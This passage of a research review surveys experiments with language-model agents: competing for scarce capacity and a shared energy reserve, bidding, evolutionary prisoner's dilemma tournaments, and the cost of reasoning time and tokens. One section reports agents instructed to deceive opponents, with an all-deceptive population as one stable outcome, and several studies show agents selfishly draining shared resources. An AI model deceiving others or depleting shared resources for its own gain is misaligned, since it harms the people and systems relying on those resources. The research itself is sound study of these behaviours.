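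Agents were instructed to maximise their own score, not to prevent overload, which gave them a reason to request often. Against three opponents that decide by coin toss, an agent that requests wins half the time, when at most one opponent also requests. An agent that holds back wins only one time in eight, when all three opponents request. Requesting remains the better choice until every agent requests about 65% of the time, at which point the system is overloaded in 57% of rounds.

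| Four agents, two units | Overload | Rate of requesting that would produce it if agents chose independently |
|---|---|---|
| Random agents that match demand to capacity | 31.25% | 50% |
| Smaller models | 53.8% | 64% |
| Agents that each maximise their own score | 57% | 65% |
| Larger models | 72.5% | 74% |

The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested agents would in equilibrium. The larger models did worse than that, so self-interest alone does not explain their behaviour. If all four agents tossed coins, they would score more on average, but each could then gain by requesting more often.

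Language models can also be poor at following a random policy. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that agents controlled only by prompts have trouble reaching stable outcomes that require randomisation. Mori and Johnson recommend letting the model choose the probability of a request and using a random number generator to make each decision.

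### Seven small models and a crossover

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, concludes that the effect of sophistication depends on the capacity ratio, C/N, the number of agents the resource can serve divided by the total number of agents. His experiment used seven agents running on six small language models, with GPT-2 used twice. Each model received the demand in recent rounds as a list of numbers and predicted the next one. Software then converted this prediction into a probability that demand would stay within capacity. Agents with a high "disposition" tended to request the resource when their model predicted spare capacity, while agents with a low disposition tended to do the opposite.

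Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agents that request independently with probability C/N |
| 2 | Identical models whose dispositions adapt to their scores |
| 3 | Different models with fixed dispositions |
| 4 | Different models whose dispositions adapt |
| 5 | The same as level 4, but agents also form groups with others of similar disposition |

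Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically. For the other levels, he ran 20 simulations of 500 rounds at each capacity from one to six units. When capacity was scarce, level 1 had the lowest overload rate and level 2 the highest. Levels 4 and 5 had almost no overload when capacity was plentiful. The overload curves crossed near a capacity ratio of 0.5, and he found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

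Forming groups helped when capacity was scarce, because it kept the agents from all acting as one herd. Seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and a lone agent. With 15 agents, level 5's overload rate was 11.9 percentage points lower than level 4's at a capacity ratio of 0.40, but 8.9 points higher at a ratio of 0.67.

The comparison with level 1 is less informative because those agents have the correct probability, C/N, built in, whereas the language-model agents are given neither the capacity nor the number of agents. The language-model agents' average rate of requesting also changes little with capacity. Their dispositions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, so if all the models made the same prediction, those following it and those opposing it would balance out, and on average half the agents would request a unit whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that demand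 at level 5 stays around three or four when capacity is plentiful.

Seven agents tossing fair coins would have the same average demand, so their overload rate is a useful comparison:

| Capacity | Level 1: chance of requesting | Level 1: overload | Seven coin-tossers: overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 29% | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 57% | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 71% | 36% | 6% |
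| 6 | 86% | 34% | 1% |

The coin-tossers also do worse than level 1 when capacity is scarce and better when it is plentiful, with a crossover between capacities of three and four. At a capacity of one, they overload the system 94% of the time, compared with 91.5% for Johnson's level 5. A crossover near 0.5 can therefore arise without any intelligence, because agents request about half the time regardless of capacity. The coin-tossers rarely overload the system at high capacity, but they also leave much of it idle, with about two and a half of six units unused on average.

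The models have between 124 million and 410 million parameters and do no intermediate reasoning before predicting the next number. Johnson argues that this is realistic for small devices without a reliable internet connection. But it means that "sophistication" here refers to diversity, adaptation and group formation, not deliberation. For larger models, he relies on the experiment with Mori, in which the agents did know the capacity and the number of agents.

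Johnson also reports that some agents do well while the system fails. At level 5 with one unit of capacity, agents that follow their model's prediction win 84.2% of rounds. An agent wins during an overload by holding back, as in Mori and Johnson's experiment, which used the same scoring rule. The system avoids overload in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least 75.7 percentage points of that win rate come from overloaded rounds, in which the winners did not use the resource. A vehicle that wins this way may save energy, but it hasn't charged its battery.

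### Reasoning effort and a shared energy reserve

What agents take now can also reduce the capacity available later. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents share an electricity reserve. Each agent generates 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day and uses 10 kWh a night, including 3 kWh that it can switch off. It can store energy in its own battery or contribute it to the reserve. Unless they cut their use, the four agents together need 11 kWh from the reserve each night. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full and stops refilling when it is empty.

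The researchers instructed each agent to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run. Agents could see the state of the reserve, but they could not communicate or see what the others had taken. Each of the 180 runs used four copies of one model for 24 rounds. The researchers varied the reserve's maximum daily refill. The table shows how far the reserve was below half full on average, as a fraction of the half-full level.

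| Model | Refill up to 11 kWh | Up to 10 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

More reasoning greatly reduced depletion by Gemini but made no statistically significant difference for GPT or Grok. This comparison tests reasoning better than Mori and Johnson's because it compares each model with itself at two effort settings. The results also suggest that one model's response to extra reasoning does not reliably predict another's.

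Even at the lowest refill rate, the agents could have preserved the reserve if each had used only about half a kWh less a night. Yet in 29 of the 30 low-effort runs at that rate, they nearly emptied it, and more than 90% of the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run.

Self-interested agents do not inevitably deplete the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that such agents would preserve it if they valued each round's electricity at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they would deplete it about as much as Grok did. The language models acted as if they gave too little weight to later rounds, though the experiment does not show whether they were impatient or failed to understand how the reserve refills.

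With the reserve, unlike in El Farol, all four agents can follow the same cautious policy without defeating its purpose, so similar reasoning need not be harmful. More reasoning can help if it makes agents consider later shortages.

### Bidding for network capacity

An auction can prevent overload by dividing the capacity among everyone who wants it, but the agents may then waste money outbidding one another. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied such an auction with agents running on Gemini Pro. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share of a network's capacity equal to its share of the total amount bid.

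In one version, two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and receive half the capacity, for a net payoff of 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they receive the same shares but each have a net payoff of 0.9. But an agent that expects its opponent to bid 0.1 can raise its payoff to about 1.21 by bidding 0.35.

When instructed to maximise the current round's payoff, the agents moved to the equilibrium. In a ten-round game whose prompt explained the benefits of low bids, they reduced their bids and came close to the best joint outcome. This is weak evidence that reasoning leads to cooperation, because the prompt also recommended that agents bid low as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones.

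With more than two agents, cooperation depended on agents seeing each other's bids. When they saw only the total, they behaved somewhat erratically, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. Yao and colleagues did not test simpler agents or vary how much the model reasoned, so their results do not show whether a simple bidding rule would have done better.

### Tests with newer models

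Some recent models can avoid choosing the same action as a copy of themselves. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without communication. Each agent knew that the others ran on the same model. The scoring scale ran from −1 (the worst possible joint result) to 1 (the best). A score of 0 meant that the agents did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium.

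In games where two players gain by choosing different actions, several small models scored below −0.5 because both copies of the model tended to make the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. If two agents follow the same random rule in a game with two actions, they choose differently at most half the time. A score this high therefore requires some difference between the copies, perhaps their roles as Player 1 and Player 2. Agents that share a charger may not have such labels.

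Sinishaw and colleagues also tested congestion games between teams, in which payoffs fall as more agents use the same resource. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, scored 0.51 in games with two actions, the highest of the 11 small models tested. Gemma 4 e4B, which the researchers do not classify as a reasoning model, scored almost the same, at 0.49. Both scored slightly below 0 in games with three actions. The researchers left GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the team games because of the expense.

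Reasoning models may also be less likely to follow a crowd. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents recommend songs, with or without seeing how many earlier agents had recommended each one. They compared five reasoning models with eight non-reasoning models, using a separate population for each model. Seeing the counts changed the distribution of recommendations in every population, but the change was 2.4 times as large for non-reasoning models as for reasoning models, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. When the list also put the most popular songs first, the change was 3.2 times as large.

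This result counts against the idea that more reasoning always makes agents behave more alike. But models with higher general capability scores also herded less, so reasoning may not be the cause. Agents also lost nothing by choosing a popular song, whereas agents in El Farol do worse when they make the popular choice. A more direct test would run one current model at several reasoning-effort settings in the El Farol game, with the same personalities and capacity.

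### Which agents would selection remove?

Of these experiments, only Li and colleagues' examines displacement, where one kind of agent loses its share of the population. They gave their poorest agents new strategies, and long memories became rare. Johnson's agents adjusted their dispositions but never replaced one another, so his experiment measures individual scores and collective overload. The other studies measure group performance. Mori and Johnson's overload rates, for example, do not show that larger models would lose to smaller ones if both competed in the same system.

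The effect of selection in Mori and Johnson's game would depend on what counts as success. Suppose three agents each request independently 74% of the time, the rate that reproduces the larger models' overload. A fourth agent that never requests would win 41% of rounds under the scoring rule, compared with 23% if it requested at the same rate as the others. If operators copied the highest scorers, agents that hold back would spread until the request rate fell to about 65%.

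If operators instead rewarded agents for the units they obtained, and an overload left every requester with nothing, the same newcomer would have a fitness of zero. An agent that always requested would obtain a unit in 17% of rounds, compared with 12% for one that requested 74% of the time. Agents that always request would therefore take over, and once all four agents requested in every round, none would obtain anything.

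## Do language-model agents that reason lose to simpler agents?

Experiments that match language models against simpler or faster agents give different results depending on whether and how they penalize reasoning. Some let an agent reason at length without penalty. In others, reasoning delays the agent's next move or uses up energy or money that it needs to keep operating. Most of the experiments use conventional language models rather than reasoning models. They mainly compare agents that use a lot of computation with agents that use little, and few vary how much a single model reasons.

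### Tournaments with free reasoning

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against ten fixed programs. These included tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move; grim trigger, which defects for the rest of the match once the opponent defects; and win-stay, lose-shift, which changes its move after a poor result. The most elaborate, a Bayesian program, estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is following and chooses the best reply.

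The language models wrote a short explanation before each move, and this did not reduce their scores. The older two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), and the newer two were GPT-4o mini (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). Their prompts included the payoffs, the match history and the probability that the match would end after each round.

Each tournament began with two copies of each of the 12 strategies. In each of five phases, every agent played every other. A strategy with N copies and an average score of F per move then received about

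N(F/F̄)²

copies in the next phase, where F̄ is the average score of the surviving strategies. Payne and Alloui-Cros squared the ratio to strengthen selection, rounded the results to whole numbers and kept the total at 24.

As in Affonso's experiment, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5. Against grim trigger, cooperating throughout earns 3 points per move. Defecting throughout earns an average of 1.4 points per move if the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, 2 if the chance is 25%, and 4 if it is 75%. Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting in the longer matches but less in the shortest.

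| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of OpenAI's model | Most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian program (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | None (all had 2) |
| Newer | 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer, with a random player added in each phase | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian program and a forgiving tit for tat (4 each) |

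In the longer matches, the language models held their initial 8% share or gained slightly, but fixed programs did best. In the shortest matches, Gemini grew to two thirds of the population, while GPT-4o mini, which cooperated in 96% of its moves, died out. Gemini's reasoning took into account that future moves hardly mattered, and it cooperated in only 2% of its moves, compared with 85% in the longest matches. The only other survivor was a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. By then nearly all the agents were defecting and earning about 1 point per move, so Gemini's success left the population much worse off.

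Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and rounding hid many differences in fitness. A strategy with two copies keeps exactly two as long as its score is between about 87% and 112% of the average. The unchanged population in one of the 25% tournaments is therefore weak evidence for their view that this match length is especially stable. The same range implies that a strategy with two copies and an average score would have lost one copy if reasoning had reduced its score by more than about 13%.

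Each tournament also kept the chance of a match ending the same throughout, so selection never rewarded adjusting to a new match length, where reasoning should help most. In the shortest matches, a program that always defects would have played almost exactly as Gemini did, but none of the ten programs always defected. If thinking had reduced Gemini's score even slightly, such a program would probably have outcompeted it. The same program would have done badly in long matches, so a better test of reasoning would vary the match length within a tournament.

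A final tournament put three language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku (2024), against the Bayesian program and a random player. It started with four copies of each and had a 10% chance of ending. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the written reasoning influenced the models' choices. When the chance of the match ending was 25%, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of a sample of moves where its explanation mentioned the match length, and in 82% of those where it did not. At 10%, there was almost no difference. This supports their argument, but only a comparison with models that move without writing an explanation could show that writing it changed the choice.

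All of these models are more than a year old, but newer ones still differ in how they use information about a match's length. In Affonso's experiment, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 often continued.

### Reasoning in advance

An agent can also reason before a game and write a program to play it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read its opponent's code. Kimi K2, a model Moonshot AI released in July 2025, wrote all the programs. Two agents played ten contests in a row, and before each new contest, each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Neither reading nor writing programs reduced their payoffs.

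Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

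Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner entered the average payoff of each pairing into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, in which the agents were either all cooperative or all deceptive. All three kinds of agent used the same model and procedure, and none followed a fixed rule, so these results show which goals spread but not whether reasoning does.

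The programs provide more relevant evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler from contest to contest, as the agents stopped analysing their opponents' code and turned to variants of tit for tat that respond only to past moves. In the Coin Game, the programs grew more complex until the last contest, and one of them simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing. The agents therefore used reasoning to find a heuristic in the game where a heuristic was nearly optimal. Once they had found it, further reasoning could add little, and any agent whose rewrite reduced its payoff would have done better to keep its old program.

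Reasoning does help models read code. In a separate test, models had to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. Reasoning step by step raised the accuracy of every conventional model, in one case from 40% to 80%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, did best at 88%.

### When thinking takes time

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on trading and the video game Street Fighter, two tasks in which slow responses are worth less. Larger models generally make better decisions but take longer. Compressing a model, by storing its numbers with fewer bits, makes it faster but can worsen its decisions. Kang and colleagues developed a method that compresses only the parts of a model where this does the least harm.

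The trading test used price data for Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024, when stock markets fell sharply around the world. When an opportunity appeared, the simulated exchange gave better prices to agents that responded sooner. The table shows the six best results.

| Parameters | Average bits per number | Response time (milliseconds) | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 | 26.5% |
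| 14 billion | 8 | 801 | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | 386 | −7.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 | −12.9% |

The larger model won even when its response took more than three times as long. Speed helped only an agent that already made good decisions, so faster versions of the large model earned more and faster versions of the smaller one lost more. The smaller model's losses correspond to the case in the pre-emption condition where the quick action's payoff, h, is negative. Thinking longer is then better regardless of the number of rivals, because missing the opportunity is better than acting badly.

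Small differences in the table mean little, because the results come from one day and two stocks. The two compressed versions of the 7-billion-parameter model responded almost equally fast, and neither speed nor judgement readily explains why the more compressed one lost less money.

In Street Fighter, a compressed 3-billion-parameter model with a response time of 195 milliseconds ranked first, ahead of every version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The fastest model in the published ranking, with 1.5 billion parameters and a response time of 142 milliseconds, came sixth because its decisions were too poor. Its extra speed also helped little, since the game can process only about five actions per second.

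Kang and colleagues also compressed the 3-billion-parameter model, starting with an 8-bit version and then reducing a growing share of its layers to 4 bits. Each compressed version played 40 matches against the original 16-bit version, which took 349 milliseconds.

| Layers reduced to 4 bits | Response time (milliseconds) | Matches won out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 222 | 29 |
| 20% | 207 | 31 |
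| 30% | 200 | 32 |
| 40% | 192 | 25 |
| 60% | 178 | 5 |
| 80% | 153 | 0 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that speed matters, because 8-bit compression hardly affects a model's judgement. If the two versions were equally likely to win, one of them would win 29 or more of 40 matches less than 1% of the time. Chance could easily explain the further rise from 29 to 32 wins, but not the collapse at 60%.

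These contests included no reasoning models or rule-based opponents. The fastest trader in the table took 386 milliseconds to respond, more than 50,000 times as long as Shaver, a trading rule, took in the Bristol measurements. A model this slow could not win the races on the London Stock Exchange, however good its judgement, since the winner was usually ahead by only 5 to 10 microseconds.

### Newer models under time pressure

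By 2026, models had improved so much that on some tasks nearly all their errors came from delay. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests this with simulated jobs in which the right decision keeps changing. In one, a call centre must stop recording while a customer reads out card details. The application follows the model's latest answer until a new one arrives, so a correct answer can become wrong before the next one replaces it.

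Each time the right decision changes, a model goes without it for about as long as the model takes to respond. At the speed Lin and Wang recorded the answers, a typical scenario lasts two minutes and the right decision changes about 22 times. Even a model that is always right but takes one second to respond would have an outdated decision, or none, in force 19% of the time.

Lin and Wang measured the share of time that the decision in effect was correct, averaged over scenarios that ran from four times faster to four times slower. Astra, Terra and Luna are models from OpenAI, whose flagship, Astra, came out in September 2026. Jev is a commercial decision-making model that responds in 0.23 seconds.

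| Model | Reasoning effort | Accuracy if time doesn't count | Share of time with the right decision in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Low | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| Terra | Low | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| Terra | None | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| Luna | Low | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| Luna | None | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | Not applicable | 62.4% | 58.5% |

Jev made the wrong decision more than a third of the time but kept the right decision in force for longer than Astra, which was almost never wrong. With reasoning turned off, Luna lost so much accuracy that its speed did not help. Terra scored slightly higher without reasoning, but the difference is within the variation between its three test runs.

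The results also depended on the task. Jev outperformed the OpenAI models in the call centre, on an assembly line and in controlling a presentation. But it scored 38.8% at helping programmers find faults in their code, compared with 51.9% for Terra with reasoning.

The models in this test did not compete with one another. Their answers lost value because the situation changed, which corresponds to s in the pre-emption condition, the rate at which opportunities disappear on their own. Delay would do more harm if the models also faced fast rivals.

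### An extinction in Sugarscape

The most one-sided result comes from ARLA's *Sugarscape*, an unreviewed post by an open-source simulation project. Sugarscape is a classic simulated world in which agents move around collecting sugar and die when they run out. The post is undated, but another on the same blog, ARLA's *From Schelling to Psyche*, is from August 2025.

The experiment had six groups of agents. One followed a simple rule of moving towards visible sugar, two learned from the results of their actions, and one moved at random. The other two used a language model, either on every turn or only occasionally, to make longer-term plans. After what the post describes as hundreds of simulations, both language-model groups averaged 0.00 survivors. The group following the simple rule averaged about 27, and the more successful learning group about 24.

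The post attributes the extinctions to agents starving while they were thinking. But it doesn't name the language model or explain how the simulation penalized agents for the time they took. If the clock stopped while they thought, as in the older trading simulators, being slow didn't hurt them. ARLA describes its software as asynchronous and able to run agents concurrently. That would make a penalty for delay possible, but it doesn't establish that there was one.

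The two language-model groups had identical results, which also counts against the post's explanation. Agents that consult a model only occasionally should lose much less time than agents that consult it every turn, so some of them should have lived longer. A technical fault could produce the same zeros. If requests to the model failed, or the simulation could not interpret the answers, the agents would have stood still and starved however good their plans were. The post gives no survival figures for the agents that moved at random. Those figures would have helped to distinguish bad decisions from no decisions.

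Two further runs would help show whether delay caused the extinctions. In one, the clock would stop while the language model answered. If its agents still died out, delay could not be the cause. In the other, agents following the simple rule would have to wait as long as the language-model agents did. If the rule-following agents survived, delay alone could not explain the extinctions. Without such controls, the result is not good evidence that reasoning is fatal in a competitive environment. The figures also do not support the post's claim that the smartest agents die first, because they include only the number of survivors at the end, not the order of deaths.

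### When tokens use up energy

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) made an agent's survival depend on how much it thinks. Five agents, each running on a different small model, chose among multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy if answered correctly. They could also discuss what to do, donate energy or stay idle. Generating T tokens with a model of S billion parameters used 0.015 × T × √S units. An agent that ran out of energy shut down unless another agent donated energy to it.

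The models came out between April 2025 and spring 2026, and all of them could reason before answering. Hansen and colleagues ran the simulation five times for up to 30 rounds. The first two columns of figures show results for agents whose goal was to maximise their own energy.

| Model | Average rounds active | Energy earned per unit used | The same, with no size penalty | Estimate if all paid the 4-billion rate |
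|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.34 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 30 | 1.13 | 2.13 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 30 | 1.42 | 2.76 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 0.55 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.2 | 0.38 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

The three smallest models stayed active throughout every run, while the two larger ones always shut down. When Hansen and colleagues removed √S from the formula, no agent shut down. The change lowered the charge per token for every model, halving it for the smallest ones because √4 is 2, so the result doesn't show that the larger models had shut down only because their charge was higher.

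The last column corrects for this by halving the figures in the column before it, to estimate the results if every agent used energy at the rate originally set for the smallest models. If behaviour stayed the same, the larger models would still use more energy than they earned, mainly because they wrote so much. Without the size penalty, Qwen3.5 9B generated about 10,200 tokens per round and the 4-billion-parameter version about 4,700. The 9B model earned somewhat more energy, roughly 230 units per round compared with 195, but not nearly enough to offset more than twice as many tokens.

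Removing the discussion before each decision helped the larger models. Without it, Qwen3 8B shut down in only one of Hansen and colleagues' five runs, although the agents chose the same question more often and had to share the reward. Agents instructed to maximise the group's total energy also kept the larger models running for longer by donating energy to restart them, but some of the small models then ran out of energy themselves.

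Every agent in this experiment was a language model that could reason, so the experiment does not compare reasoning with a fixed rule. Agents that shut down were not replaced by copies of successful ones, so it tests survival but not reproduction.

### When successful agents multiply

At least one 2026 experiment, the market of Pilgrim and colleagues, combines a price on tokens with reproduction. Instructions to answer without showing reasoning spread among the agents, and accuracy fell to 10%. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, with extended thinking turned off, so the reasoning that selection removed was what they wrote out in their answers.

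Selection was severe because an agent earned 100 units for an answer and lost 1 unit per token. The first agents used an average of 309 tokens, so a typical agent lost 209 units per round and used up its initial 1,000 units in five rounds. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens, but a typical agent still lost 60 units per round. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

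In the market that fined mistakes, the final agents used 443 tokens and were right 94% of the time. They used 283 more tokens than the final agents in the other market and were right 84 percentage points more often. Careful agents would therefore do better than quick ones if a correct answer were worth more than about 337 units (283/0.84) above a wrong one. The fine was 500 units, so reasoning would probably have spread even if that market had also charged for tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that charge for both tokens and mistakes.

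*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes another system in which language-model agents that earn more survive longer and are more likely to produce modified descendants. In one run, the agent that carried out tasks had many descendants, while the agent that planned them had comparatively few. Agents earned wealth by contributing to successful solutions, so planning may have spread less because it contributed less, regardless of its cost.

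None of these experiments lets reasoning agents and fixed rules compete for shares of a population while tokens have a price. Adding a fixed rule to Pilgrim and colleagues' market would not be a fair test, because a calculator program would answer every question correctly without using any tokens. A fair test would need tasks varied enough that no fixed rule could solve them all, and buyers who check at least some of the answers.

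## Does deployment favour fast agents, slow agents or agents that switch?

Developers can build an agent that always deliberates, one that never does, or one that deliberates only when a decision justifies it. They can also run a fast model alongside a slow one, or use a slow model to train a fast one. Which of these agents people use depends on how well they work, how much they cost and how long users are willing to wait.

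### The value of computation

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule for when an agent should stop thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the value of a computation as how much the agent can expect its decision to improve if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should take the action that currently looks best.

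Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0.6 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Without further thought, it should take the safe action. It can also run a check that predicts the risky action's outcome correctly 80% of the time but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.06. After a favourable prediction, the risky action is worth 0.8 on average, so the agent takes it. After an unfavourable one, the risky action is worth only 0.2 on average, so the agent takes the safe action. Each prediction comes up half the time, so the average payoff is 0.7 before subtracting the 0.06. Running the check therefore raises the average payoff from 0.6 to 0.64.

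A second, independent check is not worthwhile. If the first prediction is favourable, the check would raise the expected payoff only from 0.8 to 0.832. If the first is unfavourable, the check could not change the decision, because a favourable second result would only bring the odds back to even.

Rivals make checking less worthwhile. If a check carries no penalty of its own but a rival may take both options in the meantime, the first check is worthwhile only when the probability of losing both is below about 14%. For a second check after a favourable prediction, the limit falls to about 4%, because the options are now worth more to the agent and another check would tell it less.

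Calculating the exact value means considering every sequence of computations that might follow, which is generally intractable, according to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021). A common shortcut assumes that the agent will stop after the next computation, which can make it stop too early. If each check in the example subtracted 0.02 from the payoff, an agent using the shortcut would skip a second check after an unfavourable prediction. But a second check, followed by a third if the second is favourable, would raise the payoff by 0.032, more than the average of 0.026 subtracted for the checks.

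Deciding whether to think also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that an agent that reasons well may do worse by controlling its reasoning perfectly than by not controlling it at all, because without that control it can reach the same decision with less computation. Moderate control can be better than either extreme. An agent that switches therefore needs a way to tell, with little computation, when thinking will help. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes how Russell and Wefald worked out part of this calculation in advance, and *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies their rule to language models.

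### Running a fast and a slow model together

An agent can also act quickly while it continues to deliberate. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses a busy road; in Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear; and in Overcooked, it prepares meals with a partner that follows a script. Each game advances after the agent has had time to generate a set number of tokens, and applies a default action if the agent has not chosen one.

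The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model, and had to answer within each step. The planning agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which could reason for several steps before producing a series of moves. A variant of the planning agent wrote a program to choose its moves. The combined agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. While R1 worked on a long-term plan, V3 used the latest game state and R1's output so far to choose the next move.

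The table shows average scores across the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Planning by writing a program | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The planning agent failed under time pressure because it carried out plans for a situation that no longer existed. The reactive agent struggled instead with harder games. With 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 in the easy versions to 0.15 in the hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

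When AgileThinker's two models had to share a limited throughput, its average score at 8,000 tokens fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, so its advantage does not come mainly from using two models' worth of computation. But a single model could do as well or better at both ends of the range. The planning agent scored slightly higher at 32,000 tokens. At 4,000, the reactive agent won in Snake, and it also beat AgileThinker in Freeway and Overcooked when Wen and colleagues repeated the hard games with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2.

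Even the fastest of these games was slow, since 4,000 tokens took about three minutes at the speed the researchers measured. The agents also had no rivals, so the results show how well each design copes with a changing environment but not which design would displace the others.

### Learning when to act

AgileThinker divides its time between the two models in a fixed way. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide how long to think. It used versions of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger that advanced every 50 to 400 tokens. During training, the games kept running while the model reasoned, and it received new observations before it had finished. The games started at a slow pace and gradually sped up as training went on.

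The table shows how often three agents succeeded at a Frogger task that had not been part of their training.

| How the agent learned | Success at 400 tokens per step | Success at 50 tokens per step | Failures at 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waited for it | 49% | 0% | All from acting too late |
| It had to act in every step | 97% | 24% | All from bad moves |
| It chose when to act | 95% | 69% | 19% of games from acting too late, 12% from bad moves |

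At the slower pace, a fixed limit on thinking worked as well as a learned one. At the faster pace, the fixed limit forced the second agent to move before it had worked out where the cars would be. The third agent could wait in a safe place and think, or move at once when a car was coming.

In Snake, Schneider and colleagues added their changes one at a time. On familiar tasks at the fastest pace, keeping the game running during training raised the score from 0.02 to 0.55. Supplying new observations during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the pace raised it to 0.85. On an unfamiliar task, the last change added only 0.03.

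The trained agent also outperformed AgileThinker, but the comparison was uneven because AgileThinker used a model trained on games that paused while it thought. The experiment covered only one small model and two simple games without competitors, but it shows that an agent can learn when to stop thinking without calculating the value of each computation.

### Distillation: moving deliberation into training

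Developers can also avoid most of the delay by distilling a slow reasoning model into a fast one. They collect the reasoning model's outputs on many problems and train a cheaper model to reproduce them. If the cheaper model learns only the final answers, it becomes a heuristic agent whose rules came from deliberation. If it also learns to write out the intermediate steps, it still deliberates, but each token costs less.

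An example with invented prices shows when distillation saves money. Suppose a reasoning model's answer costs 5 cents and the cheap model's costs half a cent. The developer buys 100,000 reasoned answers for $5,000 and spends another $4,000 training the cheap model on them. The cheap model saves 4.5 cents per answer, so it recovers the $9,000 after 200,000 answers. If the task changes so often that the developer has to repeat this before the cheap model has given 200,000 answers, using the reasoning model every time is cheaper.

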